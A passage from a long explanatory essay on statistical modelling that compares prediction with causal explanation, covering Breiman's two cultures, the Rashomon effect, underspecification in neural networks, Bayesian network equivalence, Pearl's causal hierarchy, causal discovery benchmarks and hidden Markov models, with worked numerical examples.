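The false model predicts better than the true one with 50 fields and worse with 200. The error from its bias stays the same as the sample grows, but the reduction in variance shrinks, and the true model starts to predict better at 89 fields. Shmueli lists the conditions that favour the false model: noisy data, a weak effect of the omitted variable, a strong correlation between the predictors, and a small sample or a narrow range of the omitted variable.

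The false model also gets the effect of fertiliser wrong. Its coefficient for x₁ tends towards about 0.61 because it includes some of the benefit of the water that usually comes with the fertiliser. That is the right number for predicting the yields of farmers who behave like those in the sample, but a farmer who adds a unit of fertiliser without watering more will gain only 0.5. With 50 fields, the true model's estimate is so uncertain that it may well be further from 0.5 than the false model's. As the sample grows, though, the true model's estimate approaches 0.5, while the false model's still tends towards about 0.61.

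The researcher can predict even better by keeping irrigation and multiplying its estimated coefficient by 0.36 than by dropping it. The bias and variance due to irrigation then add up to 0.0072, compared with 0.01125 for omitting it and 0.02 for using the full estimate. Modellers call this deliberate shrinking regularisation, and they usually choose the amount by testing on held-out data. The shrunken coefficient is on average about a third of its true size, so someone who read it as the effect of irrigation would greatly underestimate that effect.

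Shmueli concludes that explanatory power and predictive accuracy are separate dimensions and that researchers should report both. Her extreme example is Ptolemaic astronomy, which navigators kept using long after astronomers had shown its theory to be wrong.

### Two cultures of statistical modelling

Breiman's *Statistical Modeling* (2001) turned this difference of aims into a dispute about how statisticians should work. He pictured nature as a black box that takes in x and puts out y. Statisticians in what he called the data modelling culture assume an equation for the inside of the box, estimate its coefficients, and draw conclusions about nature from them. Those in the algorithmic modelling culture treat the inside as unknown and look for any function that predicts y accurately in test cases. Breiman estimated that 98% of statisticians belonged to the first group and placed himself in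 the second.

He objected that conclusions from a data model are "about the model's mechanism, and not about nature's mechanism", and that the usual checks are too weak to reveal a mismatch between the two. In a simulation with seven inputs, he gradually made the true relationship more curved, and standard tests did not reject a straight-line model until the curvature was extreme.

Breiman also argued that many different models often fit equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which four witnesses report the same facts but tell very different stories. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five predictors from 30, and many of the resulting linear equations usually have errors within 1% of the lowest. Breiman illustrated this with three such equations, in which only one variable appears more than once. The effect also occurs in neural networks. When he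 fitted a small one to the same data 100 times from different random starting values, he got 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error.

Researchers call the set of all such models a Rashomon set. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) defines it as every model whose error is within a chosen relative tolerance ε of the best model's. With a tolerance of 1%, both models of the yield belong to it at either sample size. Their predictions differ slightly, so they are not observationally equivalent, and a large enough sample would separate them. But a researcher with limited data often cannot tell a near-tie from an exact one.

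Breiman's main example uses 19 variables from the records of 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died. Calling every patient a survivor would have misclassified 20.6% of them. Logistic regression, which predicts a probability from a weighted sum of the variables, misclassified 17.4% in cross-validation, where each test uses patients left out of the fitting. By the usual standard, the size of a coefficient relative to its uncertainty, variables 7 and 11 were the most important. But a regression with only those two misclassified 22.9% of patients, which is worse than calling them all survivors.

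A random forest, the type of model the economists used in Punjab, misclassified only 12.3% of patients. To find its important variables, Breiman shuffled the values of one variable at a time among the test patients and recorded how much the errors increased. Shuffling variables 12 and 17 increased them most. A forest with either one alone had an error rate of 14.3%, and a forest with both did no better, because the two are highly correlated. Logistic regression did better with variable 12 alone (a 15.7% error rate) than with all 19 variables, just as the yield model did better without irrigation.

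*Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) describes Breiman's algorithmic culture as looking for a function that predicts well, regardless of what it shows about the relations between variables. But Breiman himself named information about nature's mechanism as one of the two goals of statistics, and he concluded from the hepatitis data that more accurate models provide this information more reliably.

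The example supports this only in part. It shows that an inaccurate model can direct attention to variables that are of little use for prediction. But the forest can't be used to tell whether survival is affected by variable 12, variable 17, or some unrecorded condition that influences both. The sample is also small, so the gap between 17.4% and 12.3% amounts to about eight patients.

### The objections of Cox and Efron

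In a comment printed with the essay, the British statistician D. R. Cox accepted that a black box may be best for forecasts under conditions like those of the data, such as short-term economic forecasts or flood warnings. But people often want predictions for different conditions, such as how many fewer cancers there would be in the United States if doctors cut X-ray use by 10%. Cox argued that such predictions become more and more tentative without some understanding of the underlying process. He also suspected that weak conclusions have more to do with poor data and study design than with the method of analysis.

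Bradley Efron, who had analysed the hepatitis data himself, wrote that prediction is only occasionally enough. The post office only needs a method that reads handwritten addresses correctly, but the doctor behind the hepatitis study also wanted to understand the disease. Efron also questioned what it means to call a variable important. When he and his colleagues repeated the variable selection on many resampled versions of the data, variable 12 or 17 was selected in 60% of the versions, but variable 19 was selected in 59%.

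In his rejoinder, Breiman agreed with Cox about questions like the one on X-rays. If the data do not cover the conditions of interest, he wrote, it is reasonable to build a model from the available data, scientific common sense and knowledge of the subject. He objected to statisticians who used data models for everything. He replied to Efron that physicists accept general relativity, although it is harder to understand than Newton's equations, and extract what information they can from it. He maintained that greater accuracy justifies more faith in the variables a model identifies as important, but admitted that "importance" has no satisfactory theoretical definition.

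Cox has the stronger argument about explanation. Cutting the use of X-rays is an intervention, so Breiman's concession covers the questions that a causal explanation must answer. The comparison with physics doesn't help Breiman much either. Physicists trust general relativity partly because it correctly predicted effects that nobody had yet observed. A random forest predicts by combining the outcomes of similar past cases, so it has little basis for predicting what happens under conditions that never occurred in its data.

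### Whether a simple and accurate model explains

Breiman believed that accuracy generally requires complexity, and he called the conflict between accuracy and simplicity the Occam dilemma. He gave single decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and forests an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that Breiman's own Rashomon effect usually removes the dilemma.

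Rudin argues that when outcomes are partly random, complicated models generalise badly, so modellers have to restrict themselves to simpler ones. A larger share of these simpler models perform about equally well. A large set of good models is also likely to contain some simple ones, because a complicated function often has a simpler one close to it, as a slightly wavy curve has a straight line near it. This holds only if the simple functions can approximate the complicated ones well enough. She calls a model simple if it fits on a sheet of paper. Such models include short decision trees found by modern search methods and sums of curves with one curve for each variable. She thinks Breiman saw a conflict because he compared black boxes only with straight-line models and with trees built by his own, less thorough method.

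Rudin's experience supports this. Her team tried to predict fires and explosions in New York City's manholes from very noisy records, and no complicated method did better than logistic regression. She also cites Bruce Hoadley, another of the original commentators, whose readable credit score slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights. Breiman had dismissed Hoadley's case as an exception. Rudin limits the argument to noisy problems. The right label for a photograph of a chair is not a matter of chance, and very large networks do best on tasks of that sort.

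A simple, accurate model does not necessarily explain what it predicts, and Rudin does not say that it does. She points out that past crimes help to predict future ones without causing them. (The example is disputable, since a criminal record may keep a person out of work and so lead to more crime.) The Rashomon effect also applies to simple models. Breiman's three equations have only five variables each, but each implies that a different set of variables matters. Simplicity helps people find errors by letting them see how a model reaches its predictions, but it does not show which of several simple models describes the mechanism.

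Rudin prefers to study causes without relying on a single model. One of her methods fits many good models to many resampled datasets and reports how the importance of each variable varies among the models. Another compares cases that are almost identical except for the variable of interest. Both methods depend on which variables people recorded. If weather records include barometer readings but not the air pressure itself, nearly every good model of storms will use the barometer, so it will look important. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) therefore covers unrecorded common causes as well as the Rashomon effect.

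### The prediction-explanation fallacy

In *The Prediction-Explanation Fallacy*, Del Giudice (2024) named the mistake of using predictive models as explanations without considering the trade-offs between prediction and explanation. His main examples are classifiers that infer a person's sex from a brain scan. They are typically right more than 90% of the time, but only 60–70% after researchers control for total brain volume.

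One team reached 97% and then used the classifier's weights to report where male and female brains differ most, chiefly in the frontal and limbic lobes. Their map showed only a few scattered regions, as expected from a method that assumes most features have no effect. That assumption often improves predictions even when it is false, for the same reason that shrinking the coefficient for irrigation does. A map with few regions is therefore poor evidence that the real differences lie in few regions.

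The fallacy also occurs in the opposite direction. Another team fitted five kinds of classifier to the same scans. Each classified 86–90% of people correctly, but they relied on different regions, and the researchers took this as evidence against distinct male and female brain types. Del Giudice replies that the conclusion may be true but does not follow, because different methods can be expected to pick different regions even if the sex differences are perfectly stable. In the hepatitis data, one model could likewise rely on variable 12 and another on variable 17 without the disease itself being inconsistent. The team later acknowledged the problem and partly revised its analysis. Del Giudice makes the same criticism of a psychologist who argued that emotions have no fixed signatures in the brain because studies disagree about which patterns of activity distinguish them.

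The trade-off between bias and variance is sharpest in models with fewer parameters than data points. Prediction error can rise as the number of parameters approaches the number of data points, then fall again as more parameters are added, a pattern called double descent. Models with many more parameters than data points can have little bias, but Del Giudice sees limited explanatory value in them because their structure is so complicated.

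Del Giudice recommends fitting separate models for prediction and explanation, or examining the whole Rashomon set (all the models that predict about equally well) instead of only its best member. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) takes it as established that equally accurate models of gene activity disagree about which genes matter, and describes several ways to examine the whole set. One reports the lowest and highest importance a variable has in any model in the set. Another maps how the importance of different variables varies together across the models, which can reveal pairs in which one variable replaces the other. These methods protect against reading too much into one model, but they still use only statistical associations. As Del Giudice notes, a variable may look important only because people measured it more precisely than the real cause.

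### Equal test scores and different behaviour

Disagreement among good models would matter less if they behaved alike in use. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) tested whether they do. A pipeline (the training data, type of model and fitting procedure) is underspecified if it can produce many models with equally good held-out scores. This differs from the more familiar failure in which models learn the wrong cue because it predicts well in the training data. For example, a network learned to recognise skin cancer partly from the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots, and every accurate model fitted to those pictures would tend to use the ink. In an underspecified pipeline, some of the equally accurate models may rely on the right features while others don't, and the test score doesn't show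 which ones do.

Their simplest case is an epidemic. Let N be the population, S the number of people who can still catch the disease and I the number infected. The infections change at the rate

dI/dt = β(I/N)S − I/D,

where β is the transmission rate and D the average number of days that a person stays infectious. Early on, almost everyone is susceptible, so S ≈ N and the infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. The early counts determine this difference but not β and D separately. The following two outbreaks look the same at first:

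| | Outbreak A | Outbreak B |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission rate β, per day | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Infectious period D | 10 days | 2 days |
| Early growth rate, per day | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Share of the population infected at the peak | about 15% | about 1.5% |
| Early growth rate if people cut their contacts by a fifth | 0.06 | −0.02 |

The same reduction in contacts slows outbreak A and ends outbreak B. The equation has the right form in both cases, so the ambiguity does not come from a wrong choice of model. A fitting program that starts from a different guess for D may return a different pair of values. Medical data on how long patients remain infectious, or counts from later in the epidemic, would show which pair is correct.

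D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard neural network for classifying images, on the ImageNet collection of photographs. They changed only the random seed, which controls arbitrary choices such as the starting values of the parameters. On photographs held out from training, the copies classified 75.9% correctly on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on normal photographs gave little indication of its score on pixelated ones.

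Most of the fall in accuracy was common to all 50 copies, so the seed explains only the differences among them. Those differences depended on the test, and on photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings the standard deviation was 0.2 points. Similar results appeared in different applications. The researchers built 1,000 genetic scores for predicting eye pressure, each with a different choice among highly correlated genetic variants. The scores performed about equally well for British people, but how well a score worked for them was only weakly related to how well it worked for others (a rank correlation of 0.135). The researchers also trained 100 versions of the language model BERT to judge how similar two sentences are. The versions were about equally accurate, but the correlation between each version's gender associations for occupations and actual employment figures ranged from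 0.3 to 0.7.

Later work on language models found more agreement in some respects. *PolyPythias* (2025) describes 45 new training runs, with nine seeds for each of five model sizes up to 410 million parameters. Training followed a very similar course in most runs, with a few outliers. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the probabilities that models with different seeds assign to the next word. These probabilities first became more alike during training and then diverged, and they converged again only in larger models. Agreement was stronger for common words than for rare ones.

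Models with the same overall accuracy can disagree about individual cases. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) gives the example of two models that are both right 60% of the time but make the same prediction in only 20% of cases. The size of a Rashomon set also does not show how much its members disagree. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) reports that networks whose training differed only in the order of the examples formed large sets but mostly agreed on individual predictions. However, maps of which parts of an input influenced the prediction varied noticeably among equally accurate networks. Different techniques can produce different maps for the same network and input, so some of the variation may come from the technique.

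## Bayesian networks: one set of probabilities, several causal diagrams

Enough data would distinguish most of the models in a Rashomon set, but different Bayesian networks can fit any amount of data equally well, as the two models of the barometer and the storm did. A Bayesian network consists of a diagram, in which arrows link variables, and a table of probabilities for each variable. The data behind the probabilities often fit arrows in the opposite direction just as well, although people readily take the arrows for causes.

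### How a network answers a question

The diagram must be a directed acyclic graph, which means that nobody who follows the arrows can get back to where they started. The variables with arrows into a given variable are its parents. For each variable, the modeller supplies its probabilities for every combination of its parents' values. Multiplying these gives the joint distribution:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ given its parents) · … · P(xₙ given its parents).

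Hidden Markov models, which describe sequences in time, have the same form. The formula saves a lot of work when there are many variables. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) describes a standard test case called ALARM, a network of 37 variables and 46 arrows for monitoring patients in intensive care. Even if each variable had only two values, a full table of the joint distribution would have 2³⁷ entries, or about 137 billion. The network needs only 37 much smaller tables.

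To answer a query, one adds up the joint probabilities of the cases that match it. Suppose that 20% of people have an infection, and that 90% of infected people and 10% of uninfected people have a fever. The network has one arrow, from infection to fever, and its products are:

| | Fever | No fever |
|---|---|---|
| Infected | 0.2 × 0.9 = 18% | 0.2 × 0.1 = 2% |
| Not infected | 0.8 × 0.1 = 8% | 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% |

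In total, 26% of people have a fever, and 18/26 = 69% of them are infected. Among people without a fever, 2/74 = 2.7% are infected.

We can also draw the arrow from fever to infection. This network starts with the 26% of people who have a fever, then uses the probability of infection with a fever (69.2%) and without one (2.7%). The products are the same four numbers as before (for example, 0.26 × 0.692 = 18%), so a doctor would make the same diagnosis with either network.

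Suppose that everyone takes a drug that prevents fever. This is an intervention, so whatever used to determine fever no longer does. We therefore delete fever's factor from the product, set fever to "no" in the other factors, and leave them otherwise unchanged. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes this intervention as do(fever = no). In the first network, the remaining factor is P(infection), so 20% of people are still infected. In the reversed network, it is P(infection given no fever), which is 2.7%. A health official who trusted the reversed network would expect the drug to eliminate most infections, even though diagnoses based on the two networks are equally accurate.

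### Which diagrams observation can separate

Verma and Pearl (1990), in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*, worked out exactly when this happens. They call two diagrams equivalent if they can represent the same joint distributions. They proved that two diagrams are equivalent if and only if they have the same links, ignoring direction, and the same unshielded colliders. A collider is a variable with arrows from two others, as in a → b ← c, and it is unshielded if there is no link between a and c. The two infection networks have the same single link and no colliders, so they are equivalent.

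With three variables and links only between a and b and between b and c, there are four possible diagrams:

| Diagram | a and c overall | a and c once b is known |
|---|---|---|
| a → b → c | associated | independent |
| a ← b ← c | associated | independent |
| a ← b → c | associated | independent |
| a → b ← c | independent | associated |

The first three are equivalent because P(a) · P(b given a) and P(b) · P(a given b) both equal P(a, b), so anyone can convert the tables of one diagram into those of another. The collider isn't equivalent to them. Suppose that 20% of people have an infection and 10% were vaccinated yesterday, that the two are unrelated, and that either one always causes a fever while nothing else does. In the whole population, 20% of both the vaccinated and the unvaccinated are infected. But among people with a fever, 20% of the vaccinated are infected, compared with 100%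 of the unvaccinated, since they have no other reason for a fever. None of the other three diagrams can produce this combination of independence in the whole population and association among people with a fever.

A collider can also determine the direction of other arrows. Suppose the records show that fever is linked to sick leave, and that infection and vaccination matter to sick leave only through fever. If the arrow ran from sick leave to fever, then infection → fever ← sick leave would be another unshielded collider, and infection and sick leave would be independent overall. Since they are not independent, the arrow must run from fever to sick leave.

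It is fairly rare for a small diagram to be the only one in its equivalence class. Three variables allow 25 diagrams, which fall into 11 classes by Verma and Pearl's criterion. Only four of these classes contain a single diagram. These are the three with an unshielded collider and the one with no links. If all three variables are linked, no collider is unshielded, so all six possible diagrams are equivalent.

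### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl sorts questions about a system into three levels. Associational questions concern what one observation indicates about another, as in P(infection given fever). Interventional questions concern what would happen if someone set a variable to a chosen value, as in P(infection given do(fever = no)). Counterfactual questions concern how a past case would have turned out if something had been different, for example whether a patient who died untreated would have lived with treatment. In a note, *3 layer causal hierarchy*, Pearl writes that randomised trials can answer interventional questions, but counterfactual ones also require knowledge of the equations that describe how causes produce their effects.

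*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the levels with an invented disease. A quarter of patients are naturally resistant to it. A drug helps the resistant patients and harms the others. Doctors usually give the drug to patients with high blood pressure, which only resistant patients have.

In the records, 74% of treated patients survive, compared with 32% of untreated ones. But if everyone took the drug, only 25% would survive, compared with 40% if nobody did. The counterfactual level shows that the doctors nevertheless chose well. Only about 2% of the untreated patients who died would have survived with the drug, while almost 90% of those who lived would have died with it.

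The correct effect can be calculated from the records if somebody supplies the causal diagram. In this diagram, blood pressure influences the doctors' decision, and nothing else influences both the decision and survival except by way of blood pressure. We can therefore compare treated and untreated patients with the same blood pressure, and then weight the two groups by their size:

| Survival | High blood pressure (24% of patients) | Normal blood pressure (76%) | Weighted average |
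|---|---|---|---|
| With the drug | 100% | 1.6% | 25% |
| Without the drug | 70% | 31% | 40% |

If instead the drug caused the high blood pressure, and patients took it at random, it would be wrong to split the patients in this way. The raw figures of 74% and 32% would give the true effect of the drug. Both diagrams can fit the same records of drug, blood pressure and survival, because all three variables are linked, but they imply opposite effects on survival if everyone were given the drug.

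Bareinboim and colleagues prove that this problem is general. They describe a system by a structural causal model, a set of equations in which each variable depends on its parents and on outside influences with known probabilities. They say a higher level collapses to a lower one if every model that matches the system at the lower level also matches it at the higher. By their causal hierarchy theorem, the levels almost never collapse.

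"Almost never" here means that if we picked a model at random, using any smooth probability distribution over the possible models, the probability of picking one with a collapse would be zero. Similarly, a number picked at random between 0 and 1 has zero probability of being exactly 0.5. Collapses are still possible. For example, if X is a coin flip and Y copies X, observations and experiments together settle every counterfactual question about them.

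The qualification is needed only for the step from experiments to counterfactuals. For every system, observation alone leaves some interventional questions unanswered. Even a complete lack of correlation doesn't by itself prove a lack of effect, as one of the paper's examples shows. The patients in it fall into four equal groups. One takes a treatment and recovers, one takes it and doesn't recover, one recovers without it and would also have recovered with it, and one stays ill without it but would have recovered with it. Half of the treated and half of the untreated recover, so the records show no association. Yet if everyone took the treatment, three quarters would recover instead of half.

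The theorem does not show how often collapses occur in practice, because natural and engineered systems are not drawn from a smooth distribution. A lamp that is on exactly when its switch is on, for example, resembles the copied coin. The theorem also does not rule out answers to particular questions, since a level fails to collapse if even one question at that level stays open. Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading it as a general impossibility result, because added assumptions can bridge the levels. Those assumptions need justification, however, and *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) proves that no assumption strong enough to permit every counterfactual inference from observations and experiments can be verified statistically.

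### Whether prediction can solve causal problems

People in a LessWrong thread, *LINK*, accepted most of this and still disagreed. The thread began with an interview in which the AI researcher Yann LeCun described intelligence as all about prediction. Ilya Shpitser, who works on causal inference, replied, "Prediction cannot solve causal problems."

Shpitser gave the example of a drug whose recipients die more often than other patients. Another commenter thought it would be easy to estimate the drug's effect from the death rates, until others pointed out that doctors may have given it to the sickest patients. The commenter then suggested including each patient's health in the data, which would make the task "straightforward prediction again". Shpitser answered that somebody must know which variables to include, and that this is itself a causal question. The blood pressure example supports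 him, because including blood pressure gives the right answer under one diagram and the wrong answer under another.

Other critics said that Bayesian networks could handle such cases. Shpitser replied that Bayesian networks are statistical models, not causal ones, although the same diagram can represent either. The diagram A → B, as a statistical model, allows every joint distribution of A and B. The causal model also assumes that the value B would take if we set A is independent of the value A takes on its own, meaning that nothing else influences both.

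He also pointed out that rain is likely when the grass is wet, but hosing the lawn doesn't cause rain. A critic objected that this ignores time, since the rain comes before the wet grass. Shpitser then replaced the rain with wet grass on the neighbour's lawn an hour later. Wet grass on the first lawn comes earlier and predicts wet grass on the neighbour's, but hosing the first lawn doesn't wet the neighbour's.

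The critics' best reply was that an ordinary model can include a variable for whether somebody hosed the grass. The probability of rain given "wet and hosed" is then an ordinary conditional probability that needs no new notation. Shpitser accepted that statisticians can do this, and named Philip Dawid as one who does, but said the result is still a theory of interventions. He also responded to the suggestion that a good enough simulator could predict the effect of any action, saying that such a simulator is a causal model and that anyone who has one has already finished the science.

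Part of this dispute is about the word "prediction". Shpitser used it to mean estimating one variable from others in data of the same kind, while his critics used it for any forecast. On the substance, Shpitser seems to be right. A model can learn the effect of hosing from records of people hosing lawns, but those records come from interventions. Without such records, it needs assumptions to learn the effect. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, likewise hold that studying interventions requires assumptions beyond those needed to analyze associations.

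### Assumptions that recover the direction of an arrow

Causal discovery is the attempt to find the diagram from data using such assumptions. Verma and Pearl's procedure first takes each pair of variables and looks for a set of other variables that makes the pair independent. If there is no such set, it links the pair. Next, it examines each unlinked pair with a common neighbour, and marks the neighbour as a collider if knowing its value makes the pair dependent. Finally, it adds any arrows that follow from these colliders.

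This works only if every independence in the data comes from a missing link and none from a coincidence, an assumption known as faithfulness. Some boilers produce more heat when a sensor reports that it is getting colder outside. Let A be the outdoor temperature, C the boiler's heat and B the indoor temperature, all as deviations from their averages in suitable units:

C = −A + u and B = A + C + v = u + v,

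where u and v are independent random disturbances. The boiler exactly cancels the effect of the weather, so the indoor and outdoor temperatures are independent, while the boiler's heat is related to both. The procedure would conclude that A → C ← B, and hence that turning up the boiler doesn't warm the house.

Verma and Pearl cite a result that such exact cancellations have probability zero under reasonable assumptions. But people design heating systems to cancel the weather's effect on indoor temperature. Near-cancellations can also cause trouble, because a finite sample may not distinguish them from exact ones. *FoundCause* (Blöbaum, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) says that near-cancellations are common.

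The simple version of the procedure also assumes that no unrecorded variable influences two recorded ones. If one does, an association between infection and fever might come from a third condition that causes both. Verma and Pearl extended their method to such cases by using links with an arrowhead at each end, but the extended method determines the direction of fewer links.

Even when both assumptions hold, observational data can narrow the choice of diagram only to an equivalence class. Choosing within the class requires an assumption about how effects arise. One common choice is additive noise, Y = f(X) + noise, where the noise is independent of the cause X. This kind of equation usually holds in only one direction. Suppose X and the noise are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and Y = X + noise. Then Y is equally likely to be X or X + 1, whatever the value of X. In reverse, Y = 0 and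 Y = 2 each determine X, but when Y = 1, X could be 0 or 1. The uncertainty about X therefore depends on Y, so the reverse equation fails. The exception is a straight-line relationship in which the cause and the noise are both normally distributed (Gaussian). The equation then holds in both directions, which is why some methods require non-Gaussian noise.

The infection example shows the same asymmetry with yes-or-no variables. Fever and infection disagree in 10% of infected people and 10% of uninfected people, so this "noise" is independent of infection. But it depends on fever, since they disagree in 31% of people with a fever and 2.7% of those without. Someone who assumed that the noise is independent of the cause would therefore correctly choose infection as the cause. If 15% of uninfected people had a fever instead of 10%, the assumption would fail whichever was treated as the cause.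 Even with the original numbers, the records don't rule out that fever causes infection, with a 69% chance of infection in people with a fever and 2.7% in those without.

An experiment can tell the two diagrams apart without such an assumption about noise. If researchers give the fever drug to randomly chosen people, we can add the drug to the diagram with an arrow into fever. If infection causes fever, then drug → fever ← infection is an unshielded collider, and infection is equally common with and without the drug. If fever causes infection, the diagram is the chain drug → fever → infection, and infection is rarer among those who took the drug. *Characterizing and Learning Equivalence Classes of Causal DAGs under Interventions* (2018) uses this construction to extend Verma and Pearl's criterion to experiments in general.

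### Tests on systems with known answers

The easiest test to interpret uses pairs of variables whose causal direction is already known, such as altitude and temperature. Blöbaum and colleagues tested several methods on 102 such pairs from the Tübingen collection. DirectLiNGAM, which assumes straight-line effects and non-Gaussian noise, got 50 right, which is about chance. Their own method, FoundCause, got 78. It is a neural network trained on simulated systems with known diagrams, from which it learns which patterns in data tend to go with which arrows. Its accuracy falls from 76% to 68% if pairs from the same source count for less, and two older methods designed for pairs then do slightly better. FoundCause and these two methods still do well above chance, so ordinary data does contain some information about causal direction. But a network like FoundCause also depends on assumptions, which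 are built into the simulations used to train it.

Larger diagrams are harder to check because researchers seldom know the true one. For *The Causal Chambers*, Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann (2024) therefore built two devices whose physics they understand. One is a tunnel with a coloured light at one end, two rotating polarising filters, and sensors along its length. A computer can set most of the variables, and randomised experiments confirmed the arrows in its causal diagram. Two established methods, one of which used experimental data, found the strong linear effects of the light source on the sensors. Both had trouble with the filter angles, whose effect is nonlinear, and with some weak additional lights. A third method, designed for data over time, was tested on the other device, a wind tunnel. It did about as well as random guessing, even though the data suited its assumptions.

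For the light tunnel, *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Causal Additive Models with Optimization and Statistical Guarantees* (2025) reports that a newer procedure, which allows curved effects, produces much more accurate diagrams than competing methods. The target diagram had only eight variables and already treated the difference between the two filter angles as one of the causes. Xu, Taeb and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-Integer Programming for Causal Discovery with Unknown Hard-Intervention Targets*, used experimental data without assuming they knew which variables each experiment had altered. They tested their method mainly on simulated data, but an exploratory study with measurements from a controlled physical system suggests that it also works on real data.

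The broadest recent comparison, *CausalArena* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), is less encouraging. It tested 18 methods on 1,200 simulated systems and 13 real datasets. Each diagram received an F1 score, which combines the share of drawn arrows that are correct with the share of true arrows that the method found. A perfect diagram scores 1, and a diagram with 40% on both measures scores 0.40.

| Method | Simulated systems, observation only | Real data, observation only |
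|---|---|---|
| FoundCause | 0.52–0.63 | 0.21 |
| CDFM | 0.41–0.43 | 0.39 |
| TabCausal | 0.42–0.50 | 0.34 |

All three are neural networks trained in advance on simulated or mixed data. FoundCause scored highest on the simulations but lowest of the three on the real data, where CDFM came first. TabCausal had the best average on the seven real datasets that included experiments, at 0.46. Experiments helped some methods on these datasets, made little difference to others and made one worse. More observations of the same kind did not help much either. In simulations with 30 variables, most of the improvement came before the sample reached 1,000 cases, and FoundCause's score rose only from 0.64 to 0.66 between 1,000 and 10,000 cases.

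Part of the gap between scores on simulated and real data may come from errors in the reference diagrams. Li and colleagues note that the "true" diagrams for the real datasets come from experts or from experiments in the original studies, and that nobody has independently verified them. A method could therefore be penalized for a correct arrow that the experts left out. Some popular benchmarks inflate scores instead, because researchers generated the data from the same network the method is supposed to find. Blöbaum and colleagues report an average F1 of 0.53 for FoundCause on 14 datasets, including several generated this way. FoundCause scored 0.71 for finding the links alone, and errors in their directions account for the drop to 0.53, as one would expect from Verma and Pearl's theorem.

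Blöbaum and colleagues also tested whether three methods can recognise hidden common causes. They removed a random 15% of the variables from each of the 14 datasets, then used each method to identify which pairs of the remaining variables shared a hidden cause. The best average F1 score was 0.087. Such methods therefore do little to help check the assumption that no hidden common causes exist, and researchers who rely on that assumption have to defend it with knowledge of the subject.

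## Hidden Markov models: what the hidden states stand for

Causal discovery methods are poor at detecting hidden causes, but a modeller can also assume a hidden cause from the start. Hidden Markov models do this for sequences, such as the sounds of a sentence or the letters of a DNA strand. The modeller assumes that the system is always in one of several hidden states, and that the current state determines the probability of each observation. The model can predict the sequence well and give the probability of each state at each moment, even if the system has no such states.

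### Updating beliefs about a hidden state

The model has n hidden states and three sets of probabilities. The starting probability πᵢ is the chance that the system begins in state i. The transition probability Aᵢⱼ is the chance that it moves from state i to state j in one step. The output probability Bᵢ(y) is the chance that state i produces the observation y. Each state depends only on the one before it (the Markov property), and each output depends only on the current state.

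Suppose someone behind a screen has two coins. The first lands heads 90% of the time and the second 10%. The person picks one at random, tosses it and calls out the result. Before each further toss, there is a 10% chance that they switch coins. A listener hears only the results.

The first call is a head. The two coins were equally likely, and the first produces a head 90% of the time and the second 10%, so the listener's belief that the first coin was used rises from 50% to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 90%. The person may switch coins before the next toss, so the belief that it will use the first coin is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. The next toss is therefore a head with probability 0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.1 = 75.6%. The table continues the calculation.

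| Toss | Belief in the first coin beforehand | Probability of a head | Result | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | head | 90% |
| 2 | 82% | 75.6% | head | 97.6% |
| 3 | 88.1% | 80.5% | tail | 45.1% |
| 4 | 46.1% | 46.9% | | |

In general, if b(i) is the belief in state i before an observation y, the belief in state j for the next step is

b′(j) = Σᵢ b(i) Bᵢ(y) Aᵢⱼ / Σᵢ b(i) Bᵢ(y).

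The denominator is the probability the model gave to y, and multiplying the denominators from all the tosses gives the probability of the whole sequence. For example, the probability of two heads in a row is 0.5 × 0.756 = 37.8%. Adding up the probabilities for every possible order of coins would give the same answer, but for 100 tosses that means 2¹⁰⁰ orders, while the update rule needs only 100 steps.

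A modeller who doesn't know the probabilities usually estimates them with the Baum–Welch algorithm, a form of expectation-maximisation (EM). The algorithm starts from guessed values and calculates how probable each state was at each step, given the whole sequence of outputs. It then re-estimates the transition and output probabilities, treating these state probabilities as counts, and repeats both steps. No round can lower the likelihood, the probability that the model gives to the data. But the algorithm may stop at a local maximum, where small changes no longer improve the fit but a very different set of values would.

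### Three sets of coins with identical data

Now suppose the person draws a coin at random before every toss. After a head, the listener is still 90% sure that the first coin produced it, but the next coin is equally likely to be either one. Every toss therefore has a 50% chance of heads, whatever came before. Coins that land heads 70% and 30% of the time would give the same result, as would a single fair coin. In all three cases, any particular sequence of ten tosses has a probability of 1/1,024.

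The three models nevertheless differ on the hidden state. After a head, the first model assigns a 90% probability to its first coin, the second assigns 70%, and the third has only one coin. No number of tosses would show which model is right, but making the person keep one coin would. Heads would then come up 90% or 10% of the time under the first model, depending on the coin, 70% or 30% under the second, and 50% under the third.

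If the person keeps the coin 90% of the time, the tosses do contain information about the coins. Write 1 for a head and 0 for a tail, and let the coins land heads with probabilities 0.5 + d and 0.5 − d. The covariance at lag k is the average product of the deviations from 0.5 of two tosses that are k steps apart. Two tosses of the same coin contribute d² on average, and tosses of different coins contribute −d². If p is the chance of keeping the coin, the covariance at lag one is d²p − d²(1 − p) = d²(2p − 1), and at lag k it is

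d²(2p − 1)ᵏ.

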